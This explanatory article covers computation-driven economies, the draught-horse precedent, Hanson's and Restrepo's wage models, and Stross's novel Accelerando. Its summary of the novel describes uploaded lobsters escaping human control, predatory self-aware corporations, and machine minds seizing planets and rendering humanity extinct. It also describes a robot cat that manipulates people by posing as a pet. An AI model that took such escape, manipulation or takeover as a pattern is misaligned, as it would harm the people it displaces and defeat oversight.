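# Computation-driven economies and resource competition between humans and AI

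## What does it mean for computation to compete with people for resources?

In a computation-driven economy, computers do most or all of the productive work, and most new investment goes into building more computers. No such economy exists yet. The idea interests economists because computers and people both need matter, energy and space. If an hour of a computer's work comes to earn more than an hour of a person's, whoever controls the computers can outbid people for these resources, and it is unclear what people would then live on, or where. Charles Stross's novel *Accelerando* (2005) explores this question, and its human characters end up living around Saturn.

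Computing is a physical process. A program runs only while a chip switches electric currents, and nearly all the electricity the chip uses becomes heat, which fans, pumps or evaporating water must carry away. Making the chip takes refined materials and a very expensive factory. Running thousands of chips together takes land, a building and a high-capacity grid connection. Electricity that runs a server is unavailable for other uses, such as heating a kitchen. *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition* (2026), an economic model of cheap AI, starts from the premise that AI can lower the cost of software, design and automated production while land, location, energy connections and specialised computing capacity stay fixed or grow slowly.

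### The terms

*Compute* is computing power treated as an input to production, like labour or land. An animation studio, for example, buys both artists' hours and compute.

An *upload* is a working computer emulation of a particular human brain. Nobody has made one. Writers on this subject use the idea because an upload has, by definition, the skills of the person it emulates. An upload of a good accountant can do accounts, and the only cost of a second copy is the hardware to run it. The economist Robin Hanson later shortened "emulation" to "em".

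A *machine agent* is an AI or upload that obtains resources to maintain, improve or copy itself. A chess program on a laptop is not a machine agent, but a trading program would be if it paid its own hosting bill out of its profits and rented more servers when it had money left over.

*Subsistence cost* is the amount of resources needed to sustain and replace a person or machine. A person needs food, shelter, warmth and the means to raise children, while a server needs electricity, cooling, repairs and money set aside for its replacement.

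*Marginal product* is the extra output from one more unit of an input. If a fourth baker raises a bakery's output from 300 loaves a day to 340, her marginal product is 40 loaves a day. In a competitive market, her daily wage tends towards the value of those loaves minus the cost of the flour.

A *fixed factor* is an input whose supply nobody can expand, such as land within walking distance of a given railway station. Sunlight is also a fixed factor as long as people are confined to Earth, because they have only the sunlight that falls there. *Rent* is the income from owning a fixed factor. The owner of a car park beside the station can charge more as the town grows, even if she does nothing to the car park. But a fixed supply doesn't guarantee rent, and a half-empty car park earns little. *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition* finds the same for compute, which earns lasting rent only while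 users keep reaching the limit on how much it can process.

A worker of any kind can live by work alone only while its marginal product is worth at least its subsistence cost. A worker whose product is worth less needs some other income, most obviously rent.

### Job loss, outbidding and seizure

Warnings about machines and resources often run together three claims with different causes and different victims. Take an accountant who rents a flat.

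Machines may make a worker poorer by taking her job. Her employer buys software and stops paying her, while the prices of bread and electricity stay the same. Machines may also bid up the price of what she needs. She keeps her job and salary, but firms buying power and land for computers outbid households, so her bills rise until her salary no longer covers them. Her landlord gains because he owns some of the land. Finally, machines, or the people who run them, may take resources without paying, by diverting the river or clearing her building. Her salary would not protect her in that case, and her landlord would lose too.

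A guaranteed income would help with job loss. It would help less with outbidding, since part of the money would go to higher rents, and it would do nothing against seizure, because nobody can enforce a property right in that case. Many people could survive either job loss or outbidding alone, but surviving both at once is harder because income from work falls while the price of necessities rises.

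People can be outbid for resources even if no machine wants anything. Much of the argument in *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition* depends on whether productivity growth in one sector frees purchasing power that is then used to bid for goods in fixed supply. People who spend less on goods because machines make them cheaply may use the savings to bid against each other for houses.

Another distinction is between machines that serve human owners and machines that use resources for themselves. Present AI serves owners. *AI and the Economy* (2026) describes it as something that firms own and accumulate like capital but that does tasks traditionally associated with labour. When such a machine uses electricity, some person ultimately gets the product or the profit, so competition between humans and machines for electricity is competition between people who own many machines and people who own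 few. When a machine uses electricity for itself, there may be no person who benefits. *Humans, Artificially Intelligent Agents, and the Return of Malthus* (Korinek, 2018) drops the usual assumption that humans are agents and machines are objects. It describes both as absorbing resources to maintain, improve and multiply themselves and supplying labour in return, so a server's electricity is accounted for in the same way as a person's groceries.

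### The American draught horse

Working horses and mules are a large, well-documented case of workers whose work became worth less than their upkeep. Olmstead and Rhode (2001), in *Reshaping the Landscape*, a study of the farm tractor, put the peak population of horses and mules on American farms at 26.7 million, in 1918. A mature farm horse ate the produce of about three acres of cropland a year. Between 1880 and 1920, farm draught animals consumed the output of roughly 22 percent of harvested American cropland, and animals in cities and mines consumed another 5 percent. The cropland used for feed peaked at about 93 million acres in 1915, and farm animals also used about 80 million acres of pasture.

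Earlier machines had caused no lasting fall in demand for horses. Railways destroyed long-distance coaching in England, and the number of coaches running daily between Liverpool and Manchester fell from twenty-nine in early 1830 to one in 1833. But railways also created work for horses, because passengers and freight still had to reach the station. A forum essay, *Learning (more) from horse employment history*, cites an estimate that horse employment in English transport quadrupled between 1851 and 1901.

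The tractor began the same way. Early models could plough but could not work between rows of growing crops, so farmers who bought one kept their horses too. Manufacturers then removed the limits one at a time, introducing a general-purpose design in 1924 and rubber tyres in the 1930s. By the early 1940s, most farms no longer needed horses. Tractors supplied about 11 percent of farm horsepower in 1920, 65 percent in 1940 and 97 percent in 1960, when fewer than 3 million horses and mules remained.

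*Learning (more) from horse employment history* uses a small example to show why farmers did not keep horses for the work they were still relatively good at. Suppose that in a day a horse can plough 1 acre or haul 5 ton-miles, and a tractor can plough 5 acres or haul 50 ton-miles. The tractor is better at both, but the horse's disadvantage is smaller in ploughing, so that is its comparative advantage. A farmer with three acres to plough can give one of them to the horse and free the tractor for 10 more ton-miles of paid haulage. If that extra haulage earns less than the horse's upkeep for the day, the farmer is better off without the horse, even though it is doing the job in which it has a comparative advantage.

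Breeding evidence shows that horses failed the test in practice, first on replacement. Olmstead and Rhode compared the price of a grown horse with the cost of rearing a colt to the age of three. When that ratio fell, breeders bred less, and a lasting 10 percent drop cut the number of colts relative to the herd by roughly 7 to 9 percent. Adjusted for inflation, a mature horse in 1925 sold for less than half its 1915 price. By about 1930, breeders were producing only half of the 1.3 million colts a year needed to keep numbers steady. Older horses kept working, since a grown horse is worth keeping as long as its work covers its daily upkeep, and the average age of the herd rose from about 9 years in 1923 to over 12.5 in 1935. Few horses went to slaughter at first (about 6 percent of those that left farms in 1940), and the population shrank mostly because people stopped replacing old horses.

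Fewer horses meant less demand for hay, which became much cheaper. Falling horse and feed prices kept the animals competitive for years, especially in the South, but this only slowed the change. Commenters on the forum essay asked its author why the value of a horse's work fell faster than the price of its feed. The author's best guess was that the other costs of a horse, such as shelter, veterinary care and the farmer's own time, had not fallen. The figure given in that discussion for feed's share of upkeep came from a chatbot and is weak evidence, but Olmstead and Rhode lend the guess some support. They report that, by official estimates, tractors were saving American farmers about 760 million hours of animal care a year by 1944.

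Owners put the land to its next most profitable use. By 1960, feed crops took only 5 million acres. Farmers used the released cropland to grow food and fibre for people, and most of the pasture for dairy cows and beef cattle. White notes in *Economic History of Tractors in the United States* that some of the land went back to grassland or forest.

Tractors took horses' jobs without outbidding them for resources. They ran on fuel instead of oats, and the price of what horses needed fell. A computer economy could be harsher on people than tractors were on horses if the machines that replaced human workers also used large amounts of the land and energy that people need to live.

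In other respects people are much better placed than horses were. Horses owned nothing, so their income stopped when their work stopped paying. They also did not choose their own numbers. Breeders bred fewer foals when demand for horses fell, whereas people go on having children when employers hire less, so wages below subsistence would cause poverty long before they reduced the population. People can also operate the new machines, which horses could not. Tabarrok (2025), in *What About The Horses?*, relies on this last difference, arguing that people can use new tools and capital to raise their own output, that their abilities differ from an AI's far more unevenly than a horse's did from an engine's, and that people own the AIs and will spend some of the proceeds on one another's services. The argument is strong for the AI that firms own today, but weaker if machine agents come to hold property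 themselves.

Wassily Leontief, a Nobel laureate in economics, joked about horses' lack of a vote in his chapter of the National Research Council's *The Long-Term Impact of Technology on Employment and Unemployment* (1983; reprinted by the blog Fabius Maximus, 2015). If horses had been able to join a party, he wrote, Congress could have put 20 million unemployed ones out to pasture and charged the cost to the military budget.

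### From Ricardo to the economics of AI

The worry that machines will compete with people for resources is two centuries old. In the third edition of *On The Principles of Political Economy and Taxation* (1821), Ricardo withdrew his earlier view that machinery benefits every class. He reasoned that an employer cares about net produce, which is what remains after paying for production, while the number of people a country can support depends on its gross produce. A machine can raise net produce while lowering gross produce. In his example, horses play the role of the machine. A farmer who employs a hundred men finds that he would get a larger return by feeding horses the food that supports fifty of the men. He makes the switch, and those fifty have no work unless his income grows enough to employ them as well.

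Nine years later Senior, in *Three Lectures on the Rate of Wages*, dismissed most fears about machinery but accepted this one for what he called "animated machines". In his example, twenty farm workers produce subsistence for twenty-six people, themselves and six others who work for the farmer's own benefit. The farmer then brings in five horses, which eat as much as eight men and do the work of ten. He now has eight people working for his benefit instead of six, but the farm supports eighteen people instead of twenty-six because the horses, unlike the tractor, eat food that would have fed the other eight. (Senior has the horses replace eight men, but his totals are correct only if they replace ten.) He thought the long-run effect beneficial and the transition miserable, and said that the transition was then under way in Ireland.

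Leontief used horses and tractors to discuss automation in *Is Technological Unemployment Inevitable?* (1979), and gave the comparison its lasting form in a 1983 chapter. He argued that lower wages can delay a worker's replacement, just as smaller oat rations could have delayed the horse's, but rations can be cut only so far and tractors keep improving. This was a poor forecast of the following decades, since American unemployment mostly stayed far below its 1982 level. But the computers of those decades replaced people in some tasks and left them plenty of others, more as the locomotive did with horses than as the late tractor did.

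The idea of machines with no such gaps entered the discussion from robotics. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, argued in *Mind Children* (1988) that machines would come to match and then surpass human minds. From the 1990s, Hanson worked out what wages might look like once people could copy uploads as easily as files. Stross turned these ideas into fiction in *Accelerando*. Since 2017, academic economists, including Korinek, have built formal models in which people and machine agents draw on the same fixed supply of land and energy.

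## How does Accelerando drive people to the outer solar system?

Stross (2005), in *Accelerando*, follows three generations of one family, the Macxes, while computers take over first the economy and then most of the planets. The novel combines nine linked stories that *Asimov's Science Fiction* magazine published between June 2001 and December 2004, and Stross released it free under a Creative Commons licence. He says in a Hacker News post, under the name cstross, that he wrote the first story, "Lobsters", in 1998. In an interview twenty years after the novel came out, *Sci-fi writer Charles Stross’ dark take on Silicon Valley ‘religion’*, he said he had tried to capture the future shock of his life as an overworked programmer.

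Stross inserts short bulletins between scenes about the state of the world. They contain much of the economics and a running count of the solar system's computing power.

### Gifts and dumb matter

Manfred Macx, the hero of the early stories, lives almost without money. He invents things, patents them, signs the patents over to a foundation that lets anyone use them, and shows entrepreneurs how to make fortunes from the inventions. They repay him in kind. A consumer group pays for his hotel suite in Amsterdam, and six airlines let him fly as if he worked for them. He also accumulates reputation, which trades on a public market like shares.

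Manfred's former fiancée Pamela works for the American tax authorities and thinks he is shirking. The government estimates his debt at a little over $12 million, roughly what he would owe if he went home and charged for his ideas. She tells him that a large generation is retiring, and that within ten years about thirty percent of the population will be pensioners or people who lost their jobs to automation. She argues that gifts to foreign firms do nothing for these people. Manfred answers that allocating resources will stop being a problem within a decade.

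The third story bears out Pamela's worry. Jack is a teenage mugger in Edinburgh whose mother worked in a call centre until software took over the work. She now stacks shelves, and employers are losing interest in human shelf-stackers too. Manfred's way of life depends on always having something that other people want, which Jack's mother lacks.

Manfred's larger plan is to turn the solar system's "dumb matter" into *computronium*, matter arranged to compute as well as that amount of matter can. In a bar he tells Bob Franklin, an investor in space technology, that the solar system is a dead loss because almost none of it computes, which he measures in MIPS (millions of instructions per second) per milligram. He wants to start with the smallest bodies and go on to the Moon and Mars, though nobody in the conversation raises the question of who owns the Moon. The finished machine would be a *Matrioshka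 brain*, a nest of computing shells around the Sun in which each shell runs on the waste heat of the one inside it. He expects this to take at least twenty or thirty years.

The first step is to build a self-replicating factory on a comet. A human crew would cost too much, and Franklin doubts that anyone can write good enough control software within the decade, so Manfred suggests using uploaded lobsters. Researchers have uploaded California spiny lobsters one neuron at a time, and the uploads have absorbed a language program, escaped onto the internet and asked Manfred to help them get away from humans. He insists that Franklin hire them under an employment contract rather than buy them as software, because whatever law people apply to uploaded lobsters will later apply to uploaded people. The man whose laboratory made them, by contrast, hopes to settle his tax bill by giving the Pentagon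 uploaded cats to guide bombs.

The first minds in the book to leave for space are machine minds trying to get away from people. The quarrel over the cats also introduces the idea that others can use a mind without legal standing as a component, which Stross later applies to humans.

### Companies that need no people

In the first story, the companies formed by Microsoft's break-up have automated their legal work. They create subsidiaries and swap ownership so fast that a company no longer exists when its tax demand arrives, even though its staff still work in the same cubicles.

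In the second story, Manfred goes further and runs companies without staff. He indirectly owns more than sixteen thousand, each of which follows a script and has three other companies as its directors. He designed the network to allocate goods by calculation, as a socialist planning office would, without needing the office. Within days it has grown to 1,048,575 companies, and he uses it to hide the rights to a century of recorded music from gangsters who claim to own them. The rights to each song stay with one company for about fifty milliseconds before moving to another. Pamela's lawyer has already found a program that files a lawsuit against the network every sixteen seconds.

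Manfred means well, but he has built something close to a machine agent with a legal personality. It has no humans in it, yet it can own property, sign contracts and defend itself in court, and it acts too quickly for a human court to follow.

Gianni Vittoria, an Italian politician and former professor of Marxist economics, sees part of the danger. He likes that the companies need no people, but warns that if they ever start directing people, Manfred will have enslaved them to an abstract machine. His remedy is abundance, and he argues that uploaded minds shouldn't have to pay for processor time, just as nobody pays for air. Manfred expects humans to be obsolete as economic units within a couple of decades and hopes to make everyone rich first.

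The two men then campaign for an amendment that would let every sapient being, biological or digital, vote and own property. Without it, an uploaded mind is treated as someone's copyrighted work. They want to protect uploaded people and lobsters, but the amendment would also let machines accumulate property for themselves, and neither man says much about this. Gianni's idea of abundance also has a gap, because the solar system contains a limited amount of matter for building processors.

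### Counting the thinking power

The bulletins track how much of the solar system's thinking people still do.

| When | Computing power | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| First story | 250,000 new processors a day, each about a tenth of a brain, against 50,000 births | Machines will add more thinking power than births do within fourteen months |
| Three years later | Births and new chips each add 10²³ MIPS a day | Machines will take the lead in ten months, and the solar system will reach 1 MIPS per gram about ten years after that |
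| About 2020 | Ten microprocessors per person, doubling every fourteen months | Factories now make most of the thinking power on Earth |
| The 2030s | Over 1 MIPS per gram; people supply 10²⁸ MIPS, machines 10³³ | People supply a tiny share of the thinking, and industry has reached Jupiter |
| The 2050s | MIPS per kilogram on the steep part of an S-shaped curve | Machines have broken up Mercury and Venus |

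The first row is neat. A quarter of a million processors at a tenth of a brain each come to 25,000 brains a day, half the number of births, so a single doubling brings the two level. (The number of births is far too low. About 360,000 babies a day were born in the mid-2000s, but at this rate of growth the correction delays the crossing by only three years or so.)

Stross's most important threshold is 1 MIPS per gram, averaged over all the matter in the planets. He puts the singularity there, which he defines as the point where extrapolating progress becomes meaningless. He gives the planets' mass as 2 × 10²⁷ kilograms, so the threshold is 2 × 10³⁰ MIPS in total. That equals the thinking power of roughly 900 billion people, based on his figure for the processing power of newborn babies.

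The absolute numbers in Accelerando are inconsistent. The brain in the second story is about twenty million times as powerful as the minimum in the first, and the crossing is fourteen months away at first but still ten months away three years later. Stross also doesn't explain why 1 MIPS per gram matters more than 0.1 or 50. The ratio of machine to human computing is more useful. By the 2030s, machines in the novel do about a hundred thousand times as much computing as all human brains together, and nearly everything worth trading for happens among them.

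### The planets come apart

The first human settlers in the outer system go there by choice. Manfred's daughter Amber signs herself into a company's service to get away from her mother, Pamela. She reaches Jupiter while still a girl and sets up a tiny kingdom there. She values the distance because it frees her from other people's courts.

In Accelerando, people are uploading themselves in large numbers. In one of the novel's middle bulletins, about ten billion humans live in the solar system, and eight in ten have joined the change in some form. Machines have dismantled Mercury to build solar-powered computers, and Venus is next. Those directing the work still remember being human. They want room for more minds. If they convert everything but the Sun into computers, they can house as many minds as a galaxy would hold with ten billion people around every star.

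In Accelerando, humans are obsolete by the 2050s, and Stross names self-aware corporations as the immediate cause. The companies that Manfred's generation automated have become predatory minds. Billions of people still have bodies and refuse to upload. The inhabitants of the computing cloud around the Sun want more matter, and they think the holdouts are wasting a whole planet's silicon and rare elements. Stross adds that there will probably be a war.

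In the last three stories, the machines have dismantled or are dismantling Mercury, Venus, the Moon, Mars, the asteroid belt and Jupiter. Human refugees live in cities floating in Saturn's upper atmosphere. They call the minds that run the growing Matrioshka brain the *Vile Offspring* and understand very little of what those minds do.

The Offspring keep sending Saturn's cities men and women from history, whom they have reconstructed from surviving records. The newcomers learn from an orientation guide that they are simulations given bodies and that nobody knows why. The guide lists guesses that include historical research, entertainment, revenge and economic forgery.

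The newcomers can vote on whether to flee again. Amber leads the party that wants to leave the solar system, arguing that the Offspring will want Saturn's mass too. Her opponents would rather stay and preserve what they have. In the final story, the Macxes live around a brown dwarf, a dim failed star about three light years away.

### Economics 2.0

*Economics 2.0* is Stross's name for the system in which the machines trade. Ordinary money puts one layer between what people want and what they get. A shop will sell a coat to anyone who pays the price, whatever their reasons for wanting it. An option, a right to buy or sell later at a set price, adds more layers. Economics 2.0 replaces all these layers with a web that directly relates the traders' desires, expressed as adjustable quantities, together with the value each trader places on its own experiences.

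Stross never gives the rules of this economy, which fits the premise that no human can follow them, but his description shows why people cannot join. To trade, a mind must set out its wants at machine speed, in a form that other minds can read and bargain over. Human wants are vague, conflicting and mostly hidden from the person who has them. Someone could have their mind rebuilt to fix this, but the result would be another of the Offspring with that person's memories.

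Exclusion from Economics 2.0 is harsher than unemployment. An unemployed person can still spend her savings, but human money has no value in Economics 2.0, so people can't buy from the machines, bid against them for land or sell them their houses. Because they can't be trading partners, people have the same standing as the uploaded cats. Their bodies and their planet contain elements that are useful to the Offspring, and their minds may be worth copying, whether or not they agree to part with them.

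Trading under Economics 2.0 is also risky. Aineko, the Macxes' robot cat, has become far more intelligent than its owners and trusts no deal made under this system. The suspicion is reasonable, because when a bargain depends on what each side wants, a cleverer trader can gain by changing what the other side wants.

### The aliens had been through it

In the first story, Manfred has read that astronomers suspect most of the ordinary matter in the Andromeda galaxy is already computronium. He proposes beaming a copy of the lobsters toward it as an insurance policy. In the third story, an apparently artificial signal arrives from much closer. Amber later sends a crew of uploads, including a copy of herself, to the brown dwarf, where they find a *router*, a node in an alien communications network.

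The first creatures they meet there are scavengers that take the shape of lobsters, copied from the earlier transmission, and try to steal the crew's identities. Further in, the crew find enormous computing structures but not the civilisation that built them. Most of what remains is descended from that civilisation's commerce. The Slug, an alien that comes home with the crew, is a living corporate scam looking for somewhere to hide.

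The builders had made their own Economics 2.0 and lost to it. Stross uses the network to present the Macxes' troubles as the usual fate of a technological species, though a second invented case is no more evidence for this than the first. The network also gives a reason to think that fleeing might work. Minds in a Matrioshka brain depend on fast connections to one another, and signals take years to travel between stars, so these minds tend to stay in their home systems.

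### What actually moves people?

Stross runs several causes together, and they would not all have the same effect.

Exclusion from trade with the machines would not by itself force people to move. If the machines ignored them, a baker could still sell bread to an accountant. Both would be very poor compared with the machines, but they would have the same fields and sunlight as before.

In Accelerando, daylight still reaches Earth after Mercury is gone and a grey cloud of computers surrounds the Sun, because Stross leaves a gap in the cloud in the plane of the planets' orbits. Loss of sunlight is therefore a weak reason to leave, especially for Saturn, which gets far less light than Earth.

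Fraud is common throughout the book. In the second story, a barely intelligent program that poses as a tax inspector over the phone takes an estimated $80 billion from Americans, and later swindlers are cleverer. Fraud makes people poor or misleads them, but it doesn't take away the places where they live.

In Accelerando, people leave the inner solar system because machines, the Offspring, are taking its planets apart and turning them into computers. Amber's party wants to leave Saturn because it expects the same to happen there. The Offspring don't outbid people for the planets, since they have no need to pay and deal in nothing a human could spend. They take them by force, or simply because people can't resist. Exclusion from trade still matters because it leaves people without leverage over the machines, with no wages to withhold and no bid to make.

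*Accelerando* illustrates people being priced out less well than its reputation suggests. Its early stories show job loss and its later ones show expropriation, but the book mostly doesn't show the stage in between, when machines buy up land and energy in a market that humans can still enter.

Stross's view of the plot is bleaker than his characters' adventures suggest. In *Crib Sheet: Accelerando*, a 2013 note on his website, he wrote that most of humanity dies in the background of the novel and that the Offspring bring some of the dead back in damaged form. He blames competition, which capitalism pushes so far that mere humans can't keep up and become a slow, edible resource, like the dodo. He describes Aineko, through which the reader sees events, as a cold and abusive intelligence that uses a cat's body because people are easier to manipulate when they think they are dealing with a pet.

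A forum essay, *Accelerando as a “Slow, Reasonably Nice Takeoff” Story*, treats the same events as a fairly gentle way for AI to arrive. But Stross, posting as cstross, wrote that the whole human species is extinct by the end of the book and survives only as simulations or memories in something arguably not alive. If so, the Macxes who settle at the brown dwarf have not escaped extinction either.

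## What happens to wages when computers can do all work?

The machines at the end of *Accelerando* have no use for money, so nobody in the novel can earn a wage from them. Economists usually study a milder case, in which human and machine work are sold in the same market and machines can do every job. Some conclude that an hour of human work would earn almost nothing, while others conclude that it would earn more than it does now. They disagree mainly about how scarce compute will stay and what production needs besides compute.

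### Copying a contract lawyer

In *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson (1994) imagined a time when engineers can make uploads but still can't design an equally capable mind from scratch. His example is an upload who works as a contract lawyer. Someone offers to pay for a copy of her. She is indifferent to having copies, so she agrees if the copy's wages would cover what she regards as a minimum standard of living. The copy needs no childhood or law school. If lawyers earn well above her minimum, the copy can even borrow the money for its own hardware and repay the loan from its earnings.

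An upload contract lawyer who is willing to be copied will keep agreeing to it until one more copy would earn only the minimum she accepts. Other uploads may find copying themselves repugnant, but refusing does not protect their pay. The wage settles near the lowest amount that any competent upload lawyer will accept. By then there are more contract lawyers than before, a large fraction of them are copies of one woman, and many of the original lawyers have lost their work.

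Copying makes the supply of labour *elastic*, meaning that a small rise in pay brings in many more workers. The supply of human lawyers responds slowly because raising and training one takes about twenty-five years, so their pay can stay far above subsistence cost for generations.

Pay might stop falling because uploads refused to make copies that would live badly, or it might fall until uploads could not keep running on less. Hanson expected this reluctance to give way, since the uploads most willing to work for little would make the most copies and lenders would seek them out. He did not expect total destitution, because competition would favour copies that earned the best long-run return, and these would keep any comfort that made them more productive and give up the rest.

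An upload might need far less energy than a person. Hanson describes one with a body 7 millimetres tall that thinks and moves about 260 times as fast as a human and uses 16 watts. Adjusted to human speed, that is about 0.06 watts, compared with the roughly 100 watts a person takes in as food. The figure relies on molecular-scale computers that nobody has built, but if it is even roughly right, a wage that keeps an upload running would not feed a person.

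The argument has gaps, some of which Hanson points out. A family of copies could limit its own numbers to keep its wages up, much as a software company charges more than the cost of a download. This works only while no rival of similar skill sells copies. Governments could ban or tax copying, but a ban in one country wouldn't stop copying in others. Early uploads would also lack good bodies, so Hanson thought janitors' jobs were safer than programmers'.

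Robin Hanson expanded his scenario of an economy of ems, or computer emulations of human brains, into a book, *The Age of Em* (2016). In it, ems earn wages near subsistence, and most are copies of a few hundred very productive people. An em can copy itself for one afternoon's task, after which the copy ends or retires to a slower, cheaper speed. Simulated food and rooms cost very little, so an em need never be hungry or cold, but it spends most of its waking life working to pay for its hardware. Ordinary humans can't compete with ems for work, so they live on investments, if they have any.

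### Hanson's growth model

The lawyer's case concerns a single trade. Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, a paper he wrote in 1998 and revised around 2001, models a whole economy with one equation:

Y = A Lᵃ Kᵇ Mᵍ

Y is output and A is the general level of technology. L is labour, K is ordinary capital such as factories, roads and training, and M is computers that help workers without replacing them. The exponents measure how strongly output responds to each input. If labour's exponent, a, is 0.25, 1 percent more labour raises output by about 0.25 percent. Hanson's main change to the textbook version is to set L = H + U, where H is human labour and U is the labour of machines that can do human jobs.

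When computers can do all work, wages depend on the cost of owning a computer. The owner gives up the interest the purchase money could have earned, and the computer loses value as newer ones get cheaper. For a computer to break even, its annual earnings must equal its price times the sum of the interest rate and the rate at which computer prices fall. Suppose a machine that can replace one worker costs $100,000, interest is 5 percent, and computer prices halve every two years, which is a continuous decline of 34.7 percent a year. The machine must then earn about $39,700 a year.

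While human workers cost less than that, nobody builds machine workers, and wages rise with output per person, as they have in the past. Once the wage passes $39,700, investors build machine workers until competition brings the wage back down to what a machine must earn. From then on the wage follows the price of computers. It halves every two years and is about $1,240 after ten. (Faster growth would probably push up interest rates, which would raise the whole path, but the wage would still halve every two years.)

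To find the growth rate, Hanson turns the production equation into a statement about rates of change:

growth of Y = (growth of A + a × growth of H + g × rate at which computer prices fall) ÷ (1 − b − g)

He sets a at 0.25, b at 0.5 and g at 0.02, with the human population growing by 1.5 percent a year and general technology by 1 percent. Without machine workers, growth is (0.01 + 0.25 × 0.015 + 0.02 × 0.347) ÷ 0.48, or 4.3 percent a year. When machines can do every job, people can manufacture labour, so its exponent (a) is added to the exponent for computers (g), making a zero and g 0.27. Growth becomes (0.01 + 0.27 × 0.347) ÷ 0.23, or 45 percent a year.

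Hanson also tries a version in which customers insist on a human for some services. In this version, the exponent is 0.05 for human labor and 0.22 for computers.

| Case | Output growth per year | Output doubles in | Wages in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| No machine workers | 4.3% | 16 years | Rise about 3% a year |
| Machines can do every job | 45% | 18 months | Halve every two years |
| Some jobs only for humans | 31% | 27 months | Rise about 30% a year |

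A small set of jobs that only humans can do slows the economy slightly and reverses the outcome for workers, though wages still fall at first. When machines become competitive, these jobs can employ only a fifth of the workforce at the old wage. On Hanson's numbers, if people can change jobs freely, wages roughly halve over two years as everyone else moves into these jobs, then return to their old level about two and a half years later.

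Machines would become competitive at different jobs at different times, so a more realistic version of the model lets people's advantage over machines vary by job. Computers take the jobs where that advantage is smallest, and people move into the rest. The human wage equals a machine's earnings multiplied by the human advantage in the job at the border between the two groups. If people keep moving into jobs where their advantage is much larger, wages can keep rising while computers get cheaper. If the advantage has an upper limit, wages eventually fall almost as fast as computer prices. The model is therefore consistent with two centuries of rising wages followed by a collapse.

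Hanson's exponents add up to only 0.77, so doubling labour, capital and computers together would raise output by about 70 percent. Some other input must be limiting production. He doesn't name it, but land and energy are natural candidates. The 0.23 by which the exponents fall short of 1 is also the divisor in the 45 percent calculation. If the three exponents are a fifth larger, leaving less than 0.08 for everything else, output doubles in under six months. Because the results are so sensitive to the exponents, they are more useful as a guide to direction than as a forecast.

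He projected from the history of world growth that the economy would start doubling every one to two years, with a median date of around 2025 for the change. In 2026 the world economy is still growing by roughly 3 percent a year, a rate that doubles it in a little over two decades. A median forecast leaves half of the probability on later dates, so this is only mild evidence against his projection. It is hardly any evidence against the wage argument, which doesn't depend on a date.

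### Restrepo's wage ceiling

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, reaches a less bleak result for wages. He is a Yale economist who also sits on an advisory council of the AI company Anthropic. By artificial general intelligence, or AGI, he means knowing how to turn compute into any kind of useful work. His basic equation describes one kind of work:

X = L + Q/α

X is the amount of work done, L is the number of human hours, Q is the compute given to the task, and α is the compute that can replace one human hour. If α is 10 chip-hours, then 30 chip-hours do the work of three human hours. AGI makes α finite for every task, but that much compute can still be too expensive to use.

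When computers can do all work, the cost of the computing needed to replace a worker puts a ceiling on her wage. If matching an hour of a bookkeeper's hardest work takes ten chips as powerful as Nvidia's H100, and each chip rents for an assumed $2.50 an hour, no firm will pay her more than $25 an hour. If there are so many bookkeepers that the market pays only $15, no firm will automate the job, and she keeps it at that wage. Her ceiling depends on her hardest task because, once machines take over the easier ones, she can specialise in the task that saves the most compute.

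An H100 chip performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and Restrepo cites estimates of 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ for a human brain, the equivalent of 10 to 1,000 H100s. If matching a worker takes as much computing as her brain does, the ceiling on her wage is between $25 and $2,500 an hour. The lower figure is less than the average American hourly wage, while the higher one would limit almost no one's pay. However, existing AI does not imitate brains and can do some kinds of work with far less computing.

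Restrepo divides work into two kinds. Growth eventually stalls without *bottleneck* work, such as producing energy and food or maintaining infrastructure. *Supplementary* work is useful, but the economy can keep growing without more of it. His examples include crafts, hospitality, customer support and possibly academic economics. Machines eventually take part in all bottleneck work, because if only people did it, its price would rise until automating it became worthwhile. People keep doing some supplementary work because using compute for it would be wasteful.

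In most economies, more capital makes each worker more productive. A driver with a larger lorry delivers more, so she can earn more. In Restrepo's model, once compute can do all bottleneck work, a worker adds only what the compute needed to do her job could produce elsewhere. Doubling the number of data centres doubles the machines' output but doesn't change how much she adds, so her wage stays the same as the economy grows.

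Labour's share of income therefore tends to zero, though it may take a while. At 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ operations a second each, the brains of eight billion people have between 80,000 and 8 million times the capacity of all present computers, which Restrepo puts at 10²¹. If computing capacity doubled every year, it would match human capacity in 16 to 23 years. After that, each doubling would roughly halve the largest share that labour could have. (*A Yale economist says AGI won't automate most jobs* (Lichtenberg, 2026) gives 10¹⁸ as the figure for all human brains combined, which understates human capacity about eight-billion-fold.)

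Wages approach a positive constant in Restrepo's model, whereas in Hanson's they fall indefinitely when machines determine them. The models differ in how much an extra computer adds to output. Hanson's computers work alongside factories and other inputs that don't multiply as fast, so each additional computer adds less than the one before. In Restrepo's model, compute can do all the work alone, and each additional computer adds the same amount.

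Better software doesn't necessarily lower the ceiling on wages either. If every task needs half as much compute, each chip does twice as much work and should rent for twice as much. Replacing the bookkeeper then takes five chips at $5 instead of ten at $2.50, so the total is still $25. Her ceiling falls only if bookkeeping software improves faster than software in general.

The transition might be smooth or rough. If software is ready before there are enough chips, machines take over gradually and workers have time to move to other tasks. If chips are plentiful and software arrives in jumps, a worker may earn a large premium while her task is the last one that can't be automated, then suddenly lose it. Total wages can also fall for a time in this case.

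### When would AGI raise wages?

Restrepo concludes that workers as a group would earn more than before AGI if compute and human skill are the only scarce inputs. To prove this, he supposes that some workers set up a zone without AI and produce things as people did before. Setting up the zone can't raise total output in an efficient market, so these workers must already earn at least as much outside it as they could produce inside.

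Restrepo concedes that the proof fails if land, energy or other inputs are scarce, because the zone would then have to compete with the AI economy for them. He replies that total income from everything except compute would still rise, since it includes landowners' rents. But tenants who own no land would not receive those rents, so the rise in total income might not help them.

Restrepo's comparison is also with an economy that has no compute. In *Discussion*, their published comments on the chapter, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) point out that people start from today's partly automated economy, in which computers already make many workers more productive. Full automation could remove that benefit. They add that wages have fallen in the past when machines took over the most expert part of a job. They also doubt that workers could count on receiving the value of what they produce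 if the owners of AI gained overwhelming political power. These objections are sound, and they mean that Restrepo's result applies only to a special case.

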